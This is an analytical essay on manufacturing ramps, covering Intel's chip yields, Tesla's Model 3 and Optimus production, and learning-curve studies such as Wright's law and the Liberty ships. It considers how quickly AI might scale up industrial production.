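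A SemiAccurate article reposted in the forum thread *Intel's Future Chips* cited unnamed sources who said that the yield of fully working 10nm chips rounded to zero. Nenni thought that the yield was low but that Intel could have sold the chips at any time by accepting a smaller profit. Some participants in the thread wondered whether cobalt was part of the problem. Cobalt and the gate contact quite plausibly contributed, but Intel did not publish figures showing how many dies were lost to each new feature.

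### How much a better planner could have avoided

By April 2018, TSMC was starting volume production of its 7nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*. Node names are marketing labels, so Intel's 10nm and TSMC's 7nm can be much closer than they sound. One basis for comparison is the area of the smallest memory cell, which James gives as 0.0312 square micrometres for Intel and 0.027 for the 7nm processes that TSMC and others had announced a year earlier. Memory is only part of a chip, and Nenni still expected Intel's process to be denser overall.

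TSMC's first 7nm process did not use EUV either, so the lack of EUV cannot explain Intel's delay by itself. Unlike Intel, TSMC kept copper in its finest wires and left the gate contact in the usual place. It had also taken an intermediate step with its 10nm process, which James judged to be closer to Intel's 14nm and which was already used in chips on sale in 2017. TSMC could therefore learn from one moderate change before it attempted the next.

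Intel's three-year delay can be split roughly in half by comparison with TSMC, which began making chips of similar density about a year and a half after Intel's original 2016 target. Intel took about another year and a half. The first half of the delay may only mean that the 2016 target was unrealistic, and setting a later one would not have gotten chips to customers any sooner. Intel might have saved the second half by choosing a process more like TSMC's.

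Comparing two companies can't prove this, because TSMC also had different customers, products and engineers, and Intel might have struggled even with an easier process. Still, a good planner could have seen the danger without knowing which part would fail. If each of four new parts has an 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all four are ready is 41%. The earlier delay of Intel's 14nm process was also a warning.

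Predicting the actual defects would have been much harder. John Kibarian, who heads the yield-analysis company PDF Solutions, told the industry association SEMI that models based on physical principles "will never catch up with production". By the time the physics of one generation is well understood, engineers are working with new materials and structures. Kibarian sells a different approach, based on factory data, and a superintelligence might build much better physical models. But his account helps explain why Intel's engineers could not have solved their problems through simulation in 2015.

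Intel tried to correct its planning for its next node, 7nm. Renduchintala said in 2018 that the company had set a more balanced target that considered schedule predictability as well as density. Intel also planned to use EUV for some layers. But in July 2020, it announced that 7nm was a full year behind. Pressman (2020) reports in *Intel has fallen behind again on its next big chip manufacturing improvement* that a defect was keeping yields too low to be economical. Chief executive Bob Swan said engineers had found the root cause and saw no fundamental obstacle, but products would not arrive until late 2022 or early 2023. As a precaution, Intel prepared to use other companies' factories.

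So a more cautious target did not prevent another long delay. The more likely explanation seems to be that some serious defects appear only when a company runs the process, though Intel may still have planned badly. Better planning can reduce such surprises and leave time to deal with them.

### The 18A ramp

Intel's 18A process again introduced two major changes together: nanosheet transistors and power delivery through wiring on the back of the wafer. TSMC's N2 adopted the first but not the second. According to TechSpot's summary of an August 2025 Reuters investigation, some insiders thought Intel had taken on too much risk at once. One compared it to a "Hail Mary", a desperate long pass in American football.

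In June 2026, Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, conceded that 18A was late partly because Intel had tried to take too big a step, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews (*英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利*, 2026). Intel had responded by first stabilising the chips' performance and then working on yield month by month.

Outsiders have seen very different figures for how the ramp went:

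| Date | Reported figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Below 0.4 defects per cm² | Intel |
| Late 2024 | About 5% yield | Unnamed insiders, through Reuters; Intel disputes it |
| Summer 2025 | About 10% | Unnamed insiders, through Reuters; Intel disputes it |
| Spring 2026 | Above 60% | An estimate reposted on a forum |
| July 2026 | 85% | A bank's research note, at third hand |
| November 2026 | 70% | Intel's chief executive |

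According to TechSpot, Intel has usually waited for a yield of at least 50% before expanding production, and tends to make a profit only at around 70% to 80%. Intel planned to start high-volume production of Panther Lake, its first 18A laptop chip, in the last quarter of 2025. Zinsner expected yields to be good enough for production by then but still too low to help profit margins.

If the 10% and 70% figures are both right and measure the same thing, Intel made the improvement in about 16 months. That allows only about four full passes in sequence, although many experiments can overlap. So even a troubled process may need only a few successive learning cycles once it is close to production. But the 16 months exclude the years of development before the summer of 2025, and the ramp was not finished at 70%.

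### Why the published yields conflict

Die size is one reason. In December 2024, Pat Gelsinger, who had just left as Intel's chief executive, replied to an analyst's post about TSMC that a yield percentage means nothing unless it refers to a particular die. HotHardware's *Former Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger Sets The Record Straight* cites the analyst Ian Cutress, who calculated that 0.4 defects per square centimetre would give a yield of 8% for the largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. At the same defect density, Murphy's model also gives 8% for a die of about 8.6 cm², but 68% for a 1 cm² die.

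But die size probably doesn't explain the figures Reuters reported, because they were for a laptop chip far smaller than Cutress's example. Under Murphy's model, a 1 cm² die would yield 10% only if it had about three defects per square centimetre, more than seven times the density Intel gave. Either one of the figures was wrong, or Intel was losing many chips for reasons not included in its defect density.

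Some evidence supports the second explanation. A yield figure can refer to dies that function at all (functional yield), dies that also meet speed and power targets (parametric yield), or dies that the company can sell. Tom's Hardware reported that both functional and parametric yields on 18A were low and unpredictable when Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive in March 2025. In 2026, Intel still admitted to variability in the process. Parametric losses need not show up in a defect density.

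The November 2026 figure has the same ambiguity. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, notes that Tan gave a yield of 70% without saying what it measured. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026), says the industry would normally take such a number to mean functional yield. If it does, and the die is about 1 cm², Murphy's model implies a defect density of about 0.37 per cm², hardly better than the figure Intel gave in 2024. Much of the improvement since then may have come from fixing losses that the earlier figure left out.

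The 85% figure from July is the hardest to reconcile with the others. It came from the investment bank KeyBanc, but TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) took it from the website Wccftech, which had received the bank's research note from internet users. The number could refer to a smaller die. Under Murphy's model, a process that yields 70% for a 1 cm² die would yield about 85% for a die a little under half that size. The number could also include chips that Intel sells with faulty parts switched off. Tan had good reason to quote the highest figure he honestly could, so Intel probably had not reached 85% by the same measure four months earlier.

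Even the rate of improvement is unclear. TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026) repeats Tan's claim but does not say whether he meant percentage points. If yield started at 10% and each month's figure was 7% higher than the last, it would reach only about 30% after 16 months. If it rose by 7 percentage points a month, it would reach 70% in less than nine months. A post on SemiWiki gives the gain in percentage points and puts the yield above 60% in the spring. If that is right, progress must have slowed sharply before November, as it usually does when yields approach their maximum.

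Other signs of progress depend less on how yield is defined. Intel cut the cost of making 18A products by 40% during 2026, according to Hsiao (2026), *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*. In November, it signed an outside customer for 18A-P, an improved version of the process. Intel's manufacturing business was still losing money, and Hsiao reports a loss of US$1.9 billion.

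### What the yield specialists contributed

Tan said he turned to outside companies because 18A yields were "quite poor" when he arrived. Fintool quotes him naming PDF Solutions and KLA, which makes inspection equipment. The two companies helped Intel's engineers learn more from the wafers they were already making, rather than supplying a new process.

PDF Solutions sells software that combines data from machines, measurements, inspections, final tests and chip designs. In a factory with thousands of steps, the combined data can reveal that chips with a certain fault all passed through the same chamber or contain the same arrangement of wires. *The Yield Partnership* (Nenni, 2026) describes how Intel could use such analysis to find the causes of faults sooner and shorten its learning cycles.

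PDF Solutions also makes machines that scan unfinished wafers with an electron beam. A broken connection builds up a different charge from a good one, so it looks brighter or darker in the image. The company says one machine can test more than 60 trillion vias a year. That is about 160 billion a day, enough to find around 16 failures a day even if only one via in ten billion is bad.

Intel's experience somewhat supports the view that people learn less from experiments than they could. Its engineers were highly skilled and had a vast amount of data, but its chief executive still thought outsiders could find more in that data. An AI with full access to it might find more than the outsiders could.

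The specialists' contribution is hard to measure because yield normally rises during a ramp, and Tan also changed Intel's management and hired new people. Intel was also using its own AI tools and factory simulations, as ISES's *Optimizing Yield at Scale Using Digital Twins* (2025) describes. The accounts of the partnership come mainly from Tan, PDF Solutions and an enthusiastic trade writer, and none of them separates the specialists' contribution from these other factors.

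### Faster progress on 14A

Intel's next process, 14A, seems to be improving faster. In August 2026, Zinsner said that its defect density was ahead of target and falling more quickly than on any node since 22nm, which began production in 2011. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* cautions that a fast fall does not mean 14A has as few defects as 22nm had at the same stage, and that Intel may now count different things as defects because its inspection equipment has improved. Volume production was still about two years away.

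Intel may be learning faster on 14A because the process keeps 18A's nanosheets and its power wiring on the back of the wafer, so engineers start with what they learned from 18A. When an analyst asked in 2018 why Intel did not abandon 10nm and go straight to 7nm, Krzanich similarly replied that much of the learning would carry forward. The 7nm delay showed that this was not guaranteed, but 14A has more in common with 18A than 7nm had with 10nm, at least in how it prints its finest patterns. If earlier learning explains the faster progress, some of the time Intel spent on 18A also helped it develop 14A. Introducing nanosheets and the new power wiring one at a time might have made each easier to fix, but Intel would still have had to learn how to make both.

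## Tesla's Model 3 ramp

Tesla began making the Model 3, its first mass-market electric car, in July 2017. It took almost a year to reach an output it had promised within about five months. Much of the delay looks avoidable. Long cycle times cannot explain it, because people usually notice the same day when a machine on a car line drops a part, whereas a chip engineer may wait 60 days to see whether a change has worked.

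### From 260 cars a quarter to 5,000 a week

In May 2017, chief executive Elon Musk hoped to make 5,000 Model 3s a week sometime that year and 10,000 a week in 2018, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Hitch in Nevada gigafactory slows Tesla Model 3 production* (2017). In early July, he forecast 30 cars by the end of the month, 100 in August and more than 1,500 in September. Tesla made 260 in the whole quarter, 84% below his forecast, according to Fortune (2017).

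In August, Tesla (2017) told shareholders it was confident of making 5,000 cars a week by the end of the year. In November it moved the date to late March, and in January to the end of June.

| Date | Weekly target | Cars made in the week |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2017 | 5,000, dropped in November | 793, in seven working days |
| End of March 2018 | 5,000, cut to 2,500 in January | 2,020 |
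| Mid-April 2018 | None | 2,270 |
| End of June 2018 | 5,000 | 5,031 |

The first two output figures come from company statements reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Q4 Numbers* (2018) and *Tesla Built 34,494 Cars In The 1st Quarter* (2018). The last comes from Tesla's own announcement (Tesla, 2018).

Tesla first built 5,000 cars in a week 48 weeks after the launch party, about twice the 22 weeks it had planned. Colledani and colleagues put the typical ramp for a new car at 20 to 30 weeks, so the original target was ambitious but not absurd, at least for an experienced car maker.

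Tesla did not sustain the pace of its record week. In the next quarter, it averaged about 4,300 Model 3s a week, excluding planned shutdowns (Tesla, 2018). In the first quarter of 2019, it made 62,950, or about 4,850 a week (Tesla, 2019), less than half the rate Musk had once hoped to reach in 2018. By then, difficulty shipping cars to Europe and China may also have affected output.

### Why the slowest station sets the output

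In a chip factory, every imperfect step costs some yield. Early in a car ramp, the bigger problem is usually speed. If every car needs work from every station, the factory can produce cars only as fast as its slowest station:

output = min(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ)

Here each *r* is the number of cars a week that one station can handle.

In November 2017, Tesla (2017) published rough rates for its lines during short bursts. Stamping, painting, seat assembly and drive units had exceeded 1,000 cars a week. Body welding, battery packs and final assembly had reached about 500. The line that made battery modules was the slowest, but Tesla gave no rate for it. Suppose it could supply 100 cars a week:

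| Situation | Modules | Welding, packs and final assembly | Paint and the other fast lines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Engineers double the fast lines | 100 | 500 | 2,000 | 100 |
| They fix the modules instead | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| They then fix the middle group too | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Engineers can therefore work for months without raising output, then see it jump fivefold when they fix the station that was limiting it. Musk warned analysts to expect such jumps.

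This also makes a ramp hard to forecast. A welding line that waits for modules rarely runs at full speed for long, so its faults may stay hidden. A short burst at a rate of 500 cars a week doesn't show that the line can hold that rate all week.

### Four bottlenecks

The module line at the Gigafactory, Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, packed battery cells into modules, four of which make up a car's battery pack. Outside suppliers had built key parts of the first two of the line's four zones. On the *TSLA Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017), Musk said that the contractor responsible for making the second zone's machines work together had "dropped the ball", and that Tesla had found out only recently.

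Tesla's engineers rewrote the zone's control software in four weeks. Musk estimated that this was 20 to 30 person-years of work. He may have exaggerated, since doing that much in four weeks would normally take 260 to 390 programmers. The engineers also had to redesign some of the machinery, and Musk said that making and installing the new parts took much longer than the software. The module line remained the main bottleneck for months, and Tesla (2018) did not say it had largely solved the problem until May 2018. An AI that could write the software in an hour would have saved four weeks at most.

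Tesla avoided some of the slow work on the machinery by setting up a line that was quicker to build, in which people carried materials between small automated stations. This saved time that faster programming could not have saved. On Tesla's *TSLA Q4 2017 Earnings Call* (2018), Musk said the line was already outperforming all three of the original automatic lines. Meanwhile, Tesla's German automation team had built a better automatic line, which the company planned to take apart, ship to Nevada and reassemble in March. In May, Tesla still had not installed it, but expected to make enough modules for 5,000 cars a week without it.

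The body-welding robots at Tesla's car plant in Fremont, California, were late. Morris (2017), in *Tesla Model 3 ‘Bottlenecks’ Left Some Portions to Be Assembled by Hand*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that workers were still positioning and welding body panels by hand in early September. The robots were in place by October, but workers thought calibrating them might take another month.

The third bottleneck was the automated system that carried parts around the Fremont plant. In February 2018, Musk called it probably the most sophisticated in the world. He expected it to limit output once the modules were fixed, but thought work on it was on track. About nine weeks later, he said Tesla had removed a "crazy complex network of conveyor belts" because it didn't work. This was probably the same system, and if so, even the person running the ramp could not tell in February that it would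 fail.

The last bottleneck was general assembly, where workers and robots add the components to a painted body. According to Tesla (2018), the main assembly line relied on hundreds of robotic lifters to deliver components. The line was very densely packed and the lifters broke down too often. Suppose there were 300 lifters, they failed independently and any failure stopped the line. The line would run 74% of the time if each lifter worked 99.9% of the time, but only 5% of the time if each worked 99% of the time. Real lines can keep some spare parts beside each station so that work can continue during short stops, but a dense line has little room for them.

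Tesla added a second general assembly line, modelled on the one for its older Model S and X. *One Hell of a Ramp* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) notes that this line was in a tent. The new line assembled about 20% of the cars in the record week, or roughly 1,000. Without them, Tesla would probably have missed its target again. Tesla said the two lines had about the same quality and cost. Steven Armstrong, who ran Ford of Europe, responded to the record by saying that his company built as many cars in about four hours.

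Tesla also had to stop production to fix some of these problems. It planned about ten days of shutdowns in the second quarter of 2018, which would mean about 3,200 fewer cars at April's best rate. At June's rate, it could make up the loss in a little over a week.

### Testing the explanations

*Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (Korosec, 2018) reports that Musk called Tesla's excessive automation his own mistake and said the company was turning back to people. He gave his best example on the *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018). Tesla's battery packs had fibreglass mats on top, and a robot he called "fluffer bot" used cameras to pick up each mat and glue it down. The robot often failed and stopped the line, and human hands are much better at picking up fluff. Tesla eventually compared a car with the mats to one without them, found no difference in cabin noise and concluded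 that the mats were unnecessary.

But other heavily automated lines did well. By May 2018, the body shop and the fully automated fourth zone of the module line could each support production of more than 3,000 cars a week with almost no manual work. Most of the trouble came from robots that handled awkward materials and from systems in which one failure stopped everything. Musk said that Tesla could raise output of the Model S and X by adding workers, but that on the Model 3 lines people could not easily take over from a broken machine.

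IMD's *Tesla’s problem* (2018) similarly argues that small discrepancies, such as badly positioned parts, can build up in an automated factory until the robots cannot handle them. Robots have become more adaptable since then. Still, Tesla rescued its ramp partly by adding people who could learn a new task quickly. A factory without human workers would need robots that could learn as quickly, or simpler machines as backup.

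Musk also told CBS that Tesla had put too much new technology into the car at once. This resembles Intel's mistake with 10nm, but Tesla recovered sooner, probably because it could replace the parts of its process that failed. It could change how components moved around the factory without changing the car, whereas Intel needed its troublesome features to reach its density target. A car factory's stations also do fairly separate jobs, so it is easier to see which one is failing. Much of what was new and risky was in the factory, and the Model 3 itself was simpler than the Model S, with fewer than 100 configurations at first, compared with more than 1,500.

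The evidence that Tesla skipped pilot production is less direct. Morris points out that big car makers don't usually celebrate a launch until the production line is fully working, and Tesla held its launch party while workers were still welding bodies by hand. Musk also said the supplier had assured Tesla that the module line was in good shape, but a serious trial run would have shown that it was not.

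However, a trial run would not have made the repairs faster. If Tesla had held the trial in July and launched the car later, customers would not have received their cars any sooner. To save time, Tesla would have had to test the machines earlier, for example at the supplier's plant.

Other car makers had reason to expect some of these problems. General Motors spent heavily on robots in the 1980s, and many of them worked badly. Business Insider's *Why Tesla's Model 3 production problems are troubling* (2017) reported that sceptics had predicted Tesla would struggle to increase production, but that few expected trouble with batteries, Tesla's greatest strength. Musk later admitted that this strength had made the company overconfident about battery modules.

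So outsiders foresaw the kind of problem but not where it would occur. A good planner could still have prepared by testing every critical machine early and designing simple backups for the riskiest ones. Planners could also have seen some waste in the design before any production run. Tesla cut a hole in every battery pack for a front motor, then covered the hole in cars that had no front motor.

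None of the faults Tesla described seems to have involved unknown physics, though some of Intel's may have. Most of the six-month overrun therefore looks avoidable, and the Model 3 is fairly weak evidence that a superintelligence would need a long ramp. It is better evidence that building, installing and adjusting machines takes time even when people know what to do. Faster machine shops or spare equipment could shorten that work, but better software alone could not.

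### First ramps and repeated ramps

In the summer of 2018, Tesla announced a factory in Shanghai and expected the first cars in about three years. It broke ground in January 2019. Trial production began eight months later, about 14 months after the announcement, according to Denain and Rivière (2026) in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI.

In Shanghai, Tesla was making a car it already knew how to build. Its *TSLA Update Letter 2019 2Q* (2019) describes the line there as a simpler and cheaper second generation of the Model 3 process. The engineers could leave out what had failed in California and Nevada, such as the lifters that broke down and the robot that could not handle fluff.

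Shanghai's eight months cover construction up to the first trial cars, while the 48 weeks Tesla took to reach 5,000 cars a week began after it had built its first cars, so the two periods are not directly comparable. Shanghai's planned capacity was also lower, at 150,000 cars a year, or about 2,900 a week. Some of the speed came from building in China, where Denain and Rivière find that new factories usually take 10 to 12 months and sometimes only 6 to 9. Equivalent projects elsewhere typically take two years or more.

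Even so, Shanghai illustrates the difference between a first ramp and a repeated one. In a first ramp, the product or an important part of the process is new, so engineers have to find out how it behaves. In a repeated ramp, they copy a product and process that already work, and mainly have to deal with differences in machines, suppliers and workers. Intel's "copy exactly" policy is meant to make each new factory's ramp as close to a pure repeat as possible. Most ramps fall in between. Tesla quickly built an extra assembly line in Fremont, which was partly a repeat because it used an established assembly method for a new car.

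The difference between a first ramp and a copy affects how fast AI could expand industry. Suppose the first factory for a new machine takes 24 months to build and ramp, and each copy takes eight months. If the owner starts nine copies at once as soon as the first factory works, all ten are running after 32 months. Only the first 24 months involve much discovery. But an AI that kept redesigning the machine would face something closer to a first ramp each time, unless it could predict which changes were safe.

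### Optimus

Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, is a first ramp in almost every respect. On an earnings call in January 2025, Musk said Tesla's internal plan was to build about 10,000 of the robots that year. He doubted it would make that many but expected several thousand. A year later, he told analysts that Optimus was still in research and development and was not yet doing much work in Tesla's factories. Tesla did not say how many it had built. Denain and Rivière estimate that all manufacturers together made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so 10,000 would have been a large share.

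Musk expected Optimus output to grow slowly at first, mainly because, he said, the robot uses almost nothing from an existing supply chain, so Tesla and its suppliers have to learn to make nearly every part. He has also called the hand and forearm the hardest part of the robot to engineer. According to Denain and Rivière, each hand has roughly 50 actuators, the devices that move its joints. If other companies adopted such complex hands, the number of precision gears per robot could triple or more.

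In January 2026, Tesla planned to replace the Model S and X line in Fremont with one that could eventually make a million robots a year. That is about 19,000 a week, nearly four times the Model 3's first weekly record. Refitting the building may be easier than learning to make the robots. Denain and Rivière find that an American car plant can be refitted in 6 to 10 months, but their example is Ford, which already knew how to make cars, switching a plant from petrol cars to electric ones.

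## What learning-curve studies show about experience

Intel and Tesla are only two companies, and both had an unusually hard time. Economists and engineers have also measured improvement across hundreds of products, from cargo ships to memory chips. They usually find that a product gets cheaper to make as its maker produces more of it. If production itself causes the improvement, even a superintelligence might have to make many units before its factories became efficient. If the cause is research, better machines or the passage of time, the number of units made might matter much less.

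### Wright's law

In 1936, the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of building a plane falls with practice. Each time a plant doubled the total number it had built, the cost per plane fell by about the same percentage. The usual formula for Wright's law is

*C*(*n*) = *C*(1) × *n*^(−*b*)

Here *C*(1) is the cost of the first unit, *C*(*n*) that of the *n*th, and *b* sets how steeply cost falls. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles, so it equals 1 − 2^(−*b*). According to Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, Wright's estimates led engineers to adopt 20% as the standard learning rate for aircraft.

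A learning rate of 20% means that *b* is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64, the hundredth about $23 and the thousandth about $11. The saving from each extra unit shrinks quickly, from $20 for the second unit to about a third of a cent for unit 1,001. To halve the unit cost at any point, the maker must raise its total output to nearly nine times what it has made so far. Some engineers instead apply the formula to the average cost of all units to date, in which case the thousandth unit costs about $7.

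Wright studied plants that kept making the same plane. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright thought labour costs fell because workers gained experience and had better tools. Later researchers applied Wright's formula to whole industries and to products whose designs kept changing, where many other things can lower costs.

In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that people learn by trying to solve problems, and so learn mostly while they work. Solving the same problem repeatedly teaches less each time, which means that continued learning needs new problems. Arrow thought new machines provided them, so he measured experience by total investment to date, not by the number of units made. In his theory, each machine incorporates what people knew when they built it and does not improve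 afterwards.

The Swedish steelworks at Horndal, Arrow's best-known example, is a partial exception to this. It went 15 years without significant new investment, yet its output per hour of labour rose by about 2% a year. People there were apparently still finding better ways to use the machines they had.

### Why a falling curve does not prove that output is the cause

Practice clearly causes improvement when one person repeats one task. Psychologists have timed people practising reading upside-down text, and the times fall along a curve much like Wright's. In a factory or an industry, the cause is harder to identify because so much else changes as output grows.

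In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) explain the problem with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. Suppose cost falls by a fraction *a* each year for reasons unrelated to output, such as better machine tools from another industry. Demand grows by *d* a year on its own, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by a further *ε*%. If *b* is the true effect of experience, a researcher who simply plots cost against cumulative output will measure

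(*a* + *b* × *d*) / (*d* + *a* × *ε*)

Suppose costs fall 3% a year for reasons unrelated to production experience, demand would grow 10% a year at constant prices, and each 1% fall in price raises demand by 1%. If the true learning rate is 10%, a researcher who attributes the whole fall in costs to experience would measure 21%. With no learning from production at all, the researcher would still measure 15%. The measured rate is correct only when experience is the only cause of falling costs.

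Adding time to the analysis often fails to separate the two effects. Output tends to grow by a fairly steady percentage each year, so cumulative output and time rise together, and researchers cannot tell from the data which one matters.

The same difficulty limits what forecasting tests can show. Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested several formulas on 62 technologies by fitting each formula to the data available at a series of past dates and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law gave the best forecasts but Moore's law was "not far behind". Moore's law in this general form says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, whatever the output.

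Later tests gave similar results. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied the time-based formula to 53 technologies and found that it worked well, though each technology improved at its own rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law predicted only slightly better. When one formula was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. A forecaster can therefore use either, but finding out whether building more units would speed up progress requires a case where output did not simply rise steadily over time.

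### Liberty ships

From 1941, sixteen American shipyards built 2,580 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, for the Second World War. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) notes that labour hours per ship fell by 12% to 24% with each doubling of a yard's output. The yards seemed to be making the same ship with much the same facilities, so economists, including Robert Lucas, attributed the fall to the workers' growing experience. Lucas called the Liberty ship record the best evidence he knew of for how productivity changes on the job.

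Thompson found in the government's records that both the facilities and the ships had changed. The most detailed data came from Calship, a yard in Los Angeles. Its first Liberty ship took 273 days and 1.73 million hours of labour. Its last, after more than 300 others, took 48 days and about 475,000 hours. Those two ships alone imply a learning rate of about 14%.

But workers had started the first ship while much of the yard was still under construction. The government's initial approvals covered only about a third of what it eventually invested in Calship. Later money paid for more automatic welding, a larger area for prebuilding hull sections, and cranes that could lift bigger sections. Thompson estimated that perhaps half of the productivity growth across the programme came from how slowly each yard had built its first dozen or so ships.

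Some of the remaining gain came from lower-quality work. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, a few of them disastrous. Yards paid welders extra for fast work and supervised them badly, and the ships that took the least labour were the most likely to crack. Learning curves based on labour hours don't measure quality, so hurried welding appears in them as an improvement.

In the 1997 draft, Thompson concluded that these factors left almost nothing for learning by doing to explain at Calship. The published version, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), makes the weaker claim that estimates of learning change when they include the new investment data, and that the yards achieved part of the gain by lowering quality.

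The new cranes may themselves have been a result of experience, if managers learned from building ships which machines to buy. Thompson replies that the big investments followed directly from sudden increases in the government's orders, which seems right for their timing and size. But Vice Admiral Vickery, who helped run the programme, told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted", and he went from yard to yard passing on what was working elsewhere. So experience probably influenced what the yards bought, but they could have had many of the cranes from the start if anyone had known how many ships would be needed.

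### Wartime production as a whole

Lafond and colleagues studied a much wider range of wartime goods. The armed forces bought what the war required with little regard to price, so falling costs did little to raise demand. Production also rose quickly and then levelled off or fell, which made it easier to separate the effects of cumulative output from those of time.

Ford began making an armoured car in May 1943. Production reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling, roughly in line with the rise in the total number built. This suggests that the gains did not depend on a high rate of production.

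The researchers assembled three sets of data and estimated how much of the improvement went with experience and how much with time:

| Data | Size | Learning rate after allowing for time | Share of improvement that went with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 series | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of munitions | 523 products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

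The learning rates are converted from the exponents in the preferred analysis. A simple fit to the labour data that does not allow for time gives a learning rate of 20%, the same as Wright's.

Lafond and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to time. They conclude that a government can probably make a product cheaper by ordering more of it. The effect differed greatly between products, though, and the evidence from contract prices is fragile. When they allowed for a separate time trend in each branch of the War Department, the effect of experience on prices disappeared, although the margin of error was wide.

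The half of the improvement that the researchers attributed to experience is probably too high as an estimate of what people learned by making things. In this analysis, experience stands for everything that grew along with a product's output, including research and new machinery. The researchers had no monthly figures for research on each product. Labour hours fell more than seven times as fast as the two measures of cost, perhaps partly because factories were installing more equipment.

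### Research that follows the sales

In *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) estimated learning curves for 221 specialty chemicals made by one large company. They then used the company's detailed cost and research records, and what its staff told them, to find out why some chemicals got cheaper much faster than others.

Costs fell most closely in line with output for the chemicals the company had deliberately tried to improve, mainly through research on the production process. Experience in the plant had not generally prompted that research or supplied the ideas for it. The company chose research projects by how much of each chemical it expected to sell. Saving $1 a kilogram is worth $1 million a year on a chemical that sells a million kilograms a year, but only $10,000 on one that sells 10,000. Chemicals that had sold well were usually expected to keep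 selling well, so the company did more research on them and their costs fell.

This was one company, and it sold mature kinds of product to industrial customers. Shipyard workers may well learn more from repetition. But researchers could see what caused the savings here, and it was mostly not production experience.

Some economists add research to Wright's formula as a second factor:

*C* = *C*(1) × *n*^(−*b*) × *R*^(−*c*)

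*R* is accumulated research, measured relative to its level when production began, and *c* is its effect on cost. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) says that the version that includes only output remains more common because data on research are scarce. Adding research wouldn't fully solve the problem, because companies like the one Sinclair and colleagues studied spend most on research where output is highest.

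Technologies can also improve a great deal before anyone sells them, as Lafond and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work. Some drug makers work out much of their production process in the laboratory. If research causes many learning curves, AI could help companies achieve savings sooner that now take years of sales. It could also study products that sell too little to justify an engineer's time. However, process research usually includes physical trials in a laboratory or pilot plant. Doing this research earlier could reduce the number of units a factory has to make before it becomes efficient, but some trials would still be needed.

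### Where a factory keeps what it has learned

If workers' skill held most of the knowledge, each new factory would have to train its own people, or robots, almost from the beginning. Levitt, List and Syverson tested this in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013), using data that tracked defects at hundreds of separate processes along the line in a major car maker's assembly plant.

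The plant began production with one shift and added a second some weeks later. The second shift's workers had not been through the first shift's early weeks of mistakes, yet their cars started with about as few defects as the first shift's cars had by then. If the knowledge had been in the workers, the second shift's cars should have had many more defects at first.

Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of the knowledge did not stay with the plant's workers, even though much of it had come through them. If a worker reports that a bracket keeps scratching a door and an engineer moves the bracket, everyone who later works at that station will make fewer scratches, even if they never hear about the problem. The plant had systems for measuring performance and acting on the results, which fits this explanation. A badly run plant might depend more on what individuals remember. In the wartime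 shipyards, rates of improvement differed more between yards than between types of ship within a yard, which also suggests that management matters.

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, and Benkard obtained the labour hours for each one. By the 112th plane, labour had fallen to 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first plane took. That is a learning rate of about 23%. The hours then rose to a second peak at plane 181.

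A strike in late 1977 came near the start of the rise, but the peak came more than two years later, when output was high again. Neither the strike nor idle workers kept on the payroll during a slump can therefore fully explain it. Benkard argues that the company had forgotten some of what it knew. Production varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and Lockheed laid workers off when orders fell. When orders recovered, it often could not rehire the same people. Under the union's seniority rules, filling a single vacancy could also move as many as ten workers into different jobs. Lockheed had also introduced a shorter version of the plane in 1978, and experience with the older versions only partly carried over.

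Economists can model forgetting by assuming that a share of past experience disappears each month. If a company makes two planes a month and loses 4% of its accumulated experience each month, its experience will level off at the equivalent of 50 planes, however many it has built in total. If it then makes only one plane a month, its experience will gradually fall to the equivalent of 25 planes. With a learning rate of 20%, that would raise the cost of each plane by 25%.

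Not every industry forgets like this. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found that wartime shipyards forgot much more slowly than earlier studies had reported, and perhaps not at all. Airliner production may be unusual because it is so slow. According to Benkard, workers could spend up to four weeks on one assembly, so they had few chances to practise each task.

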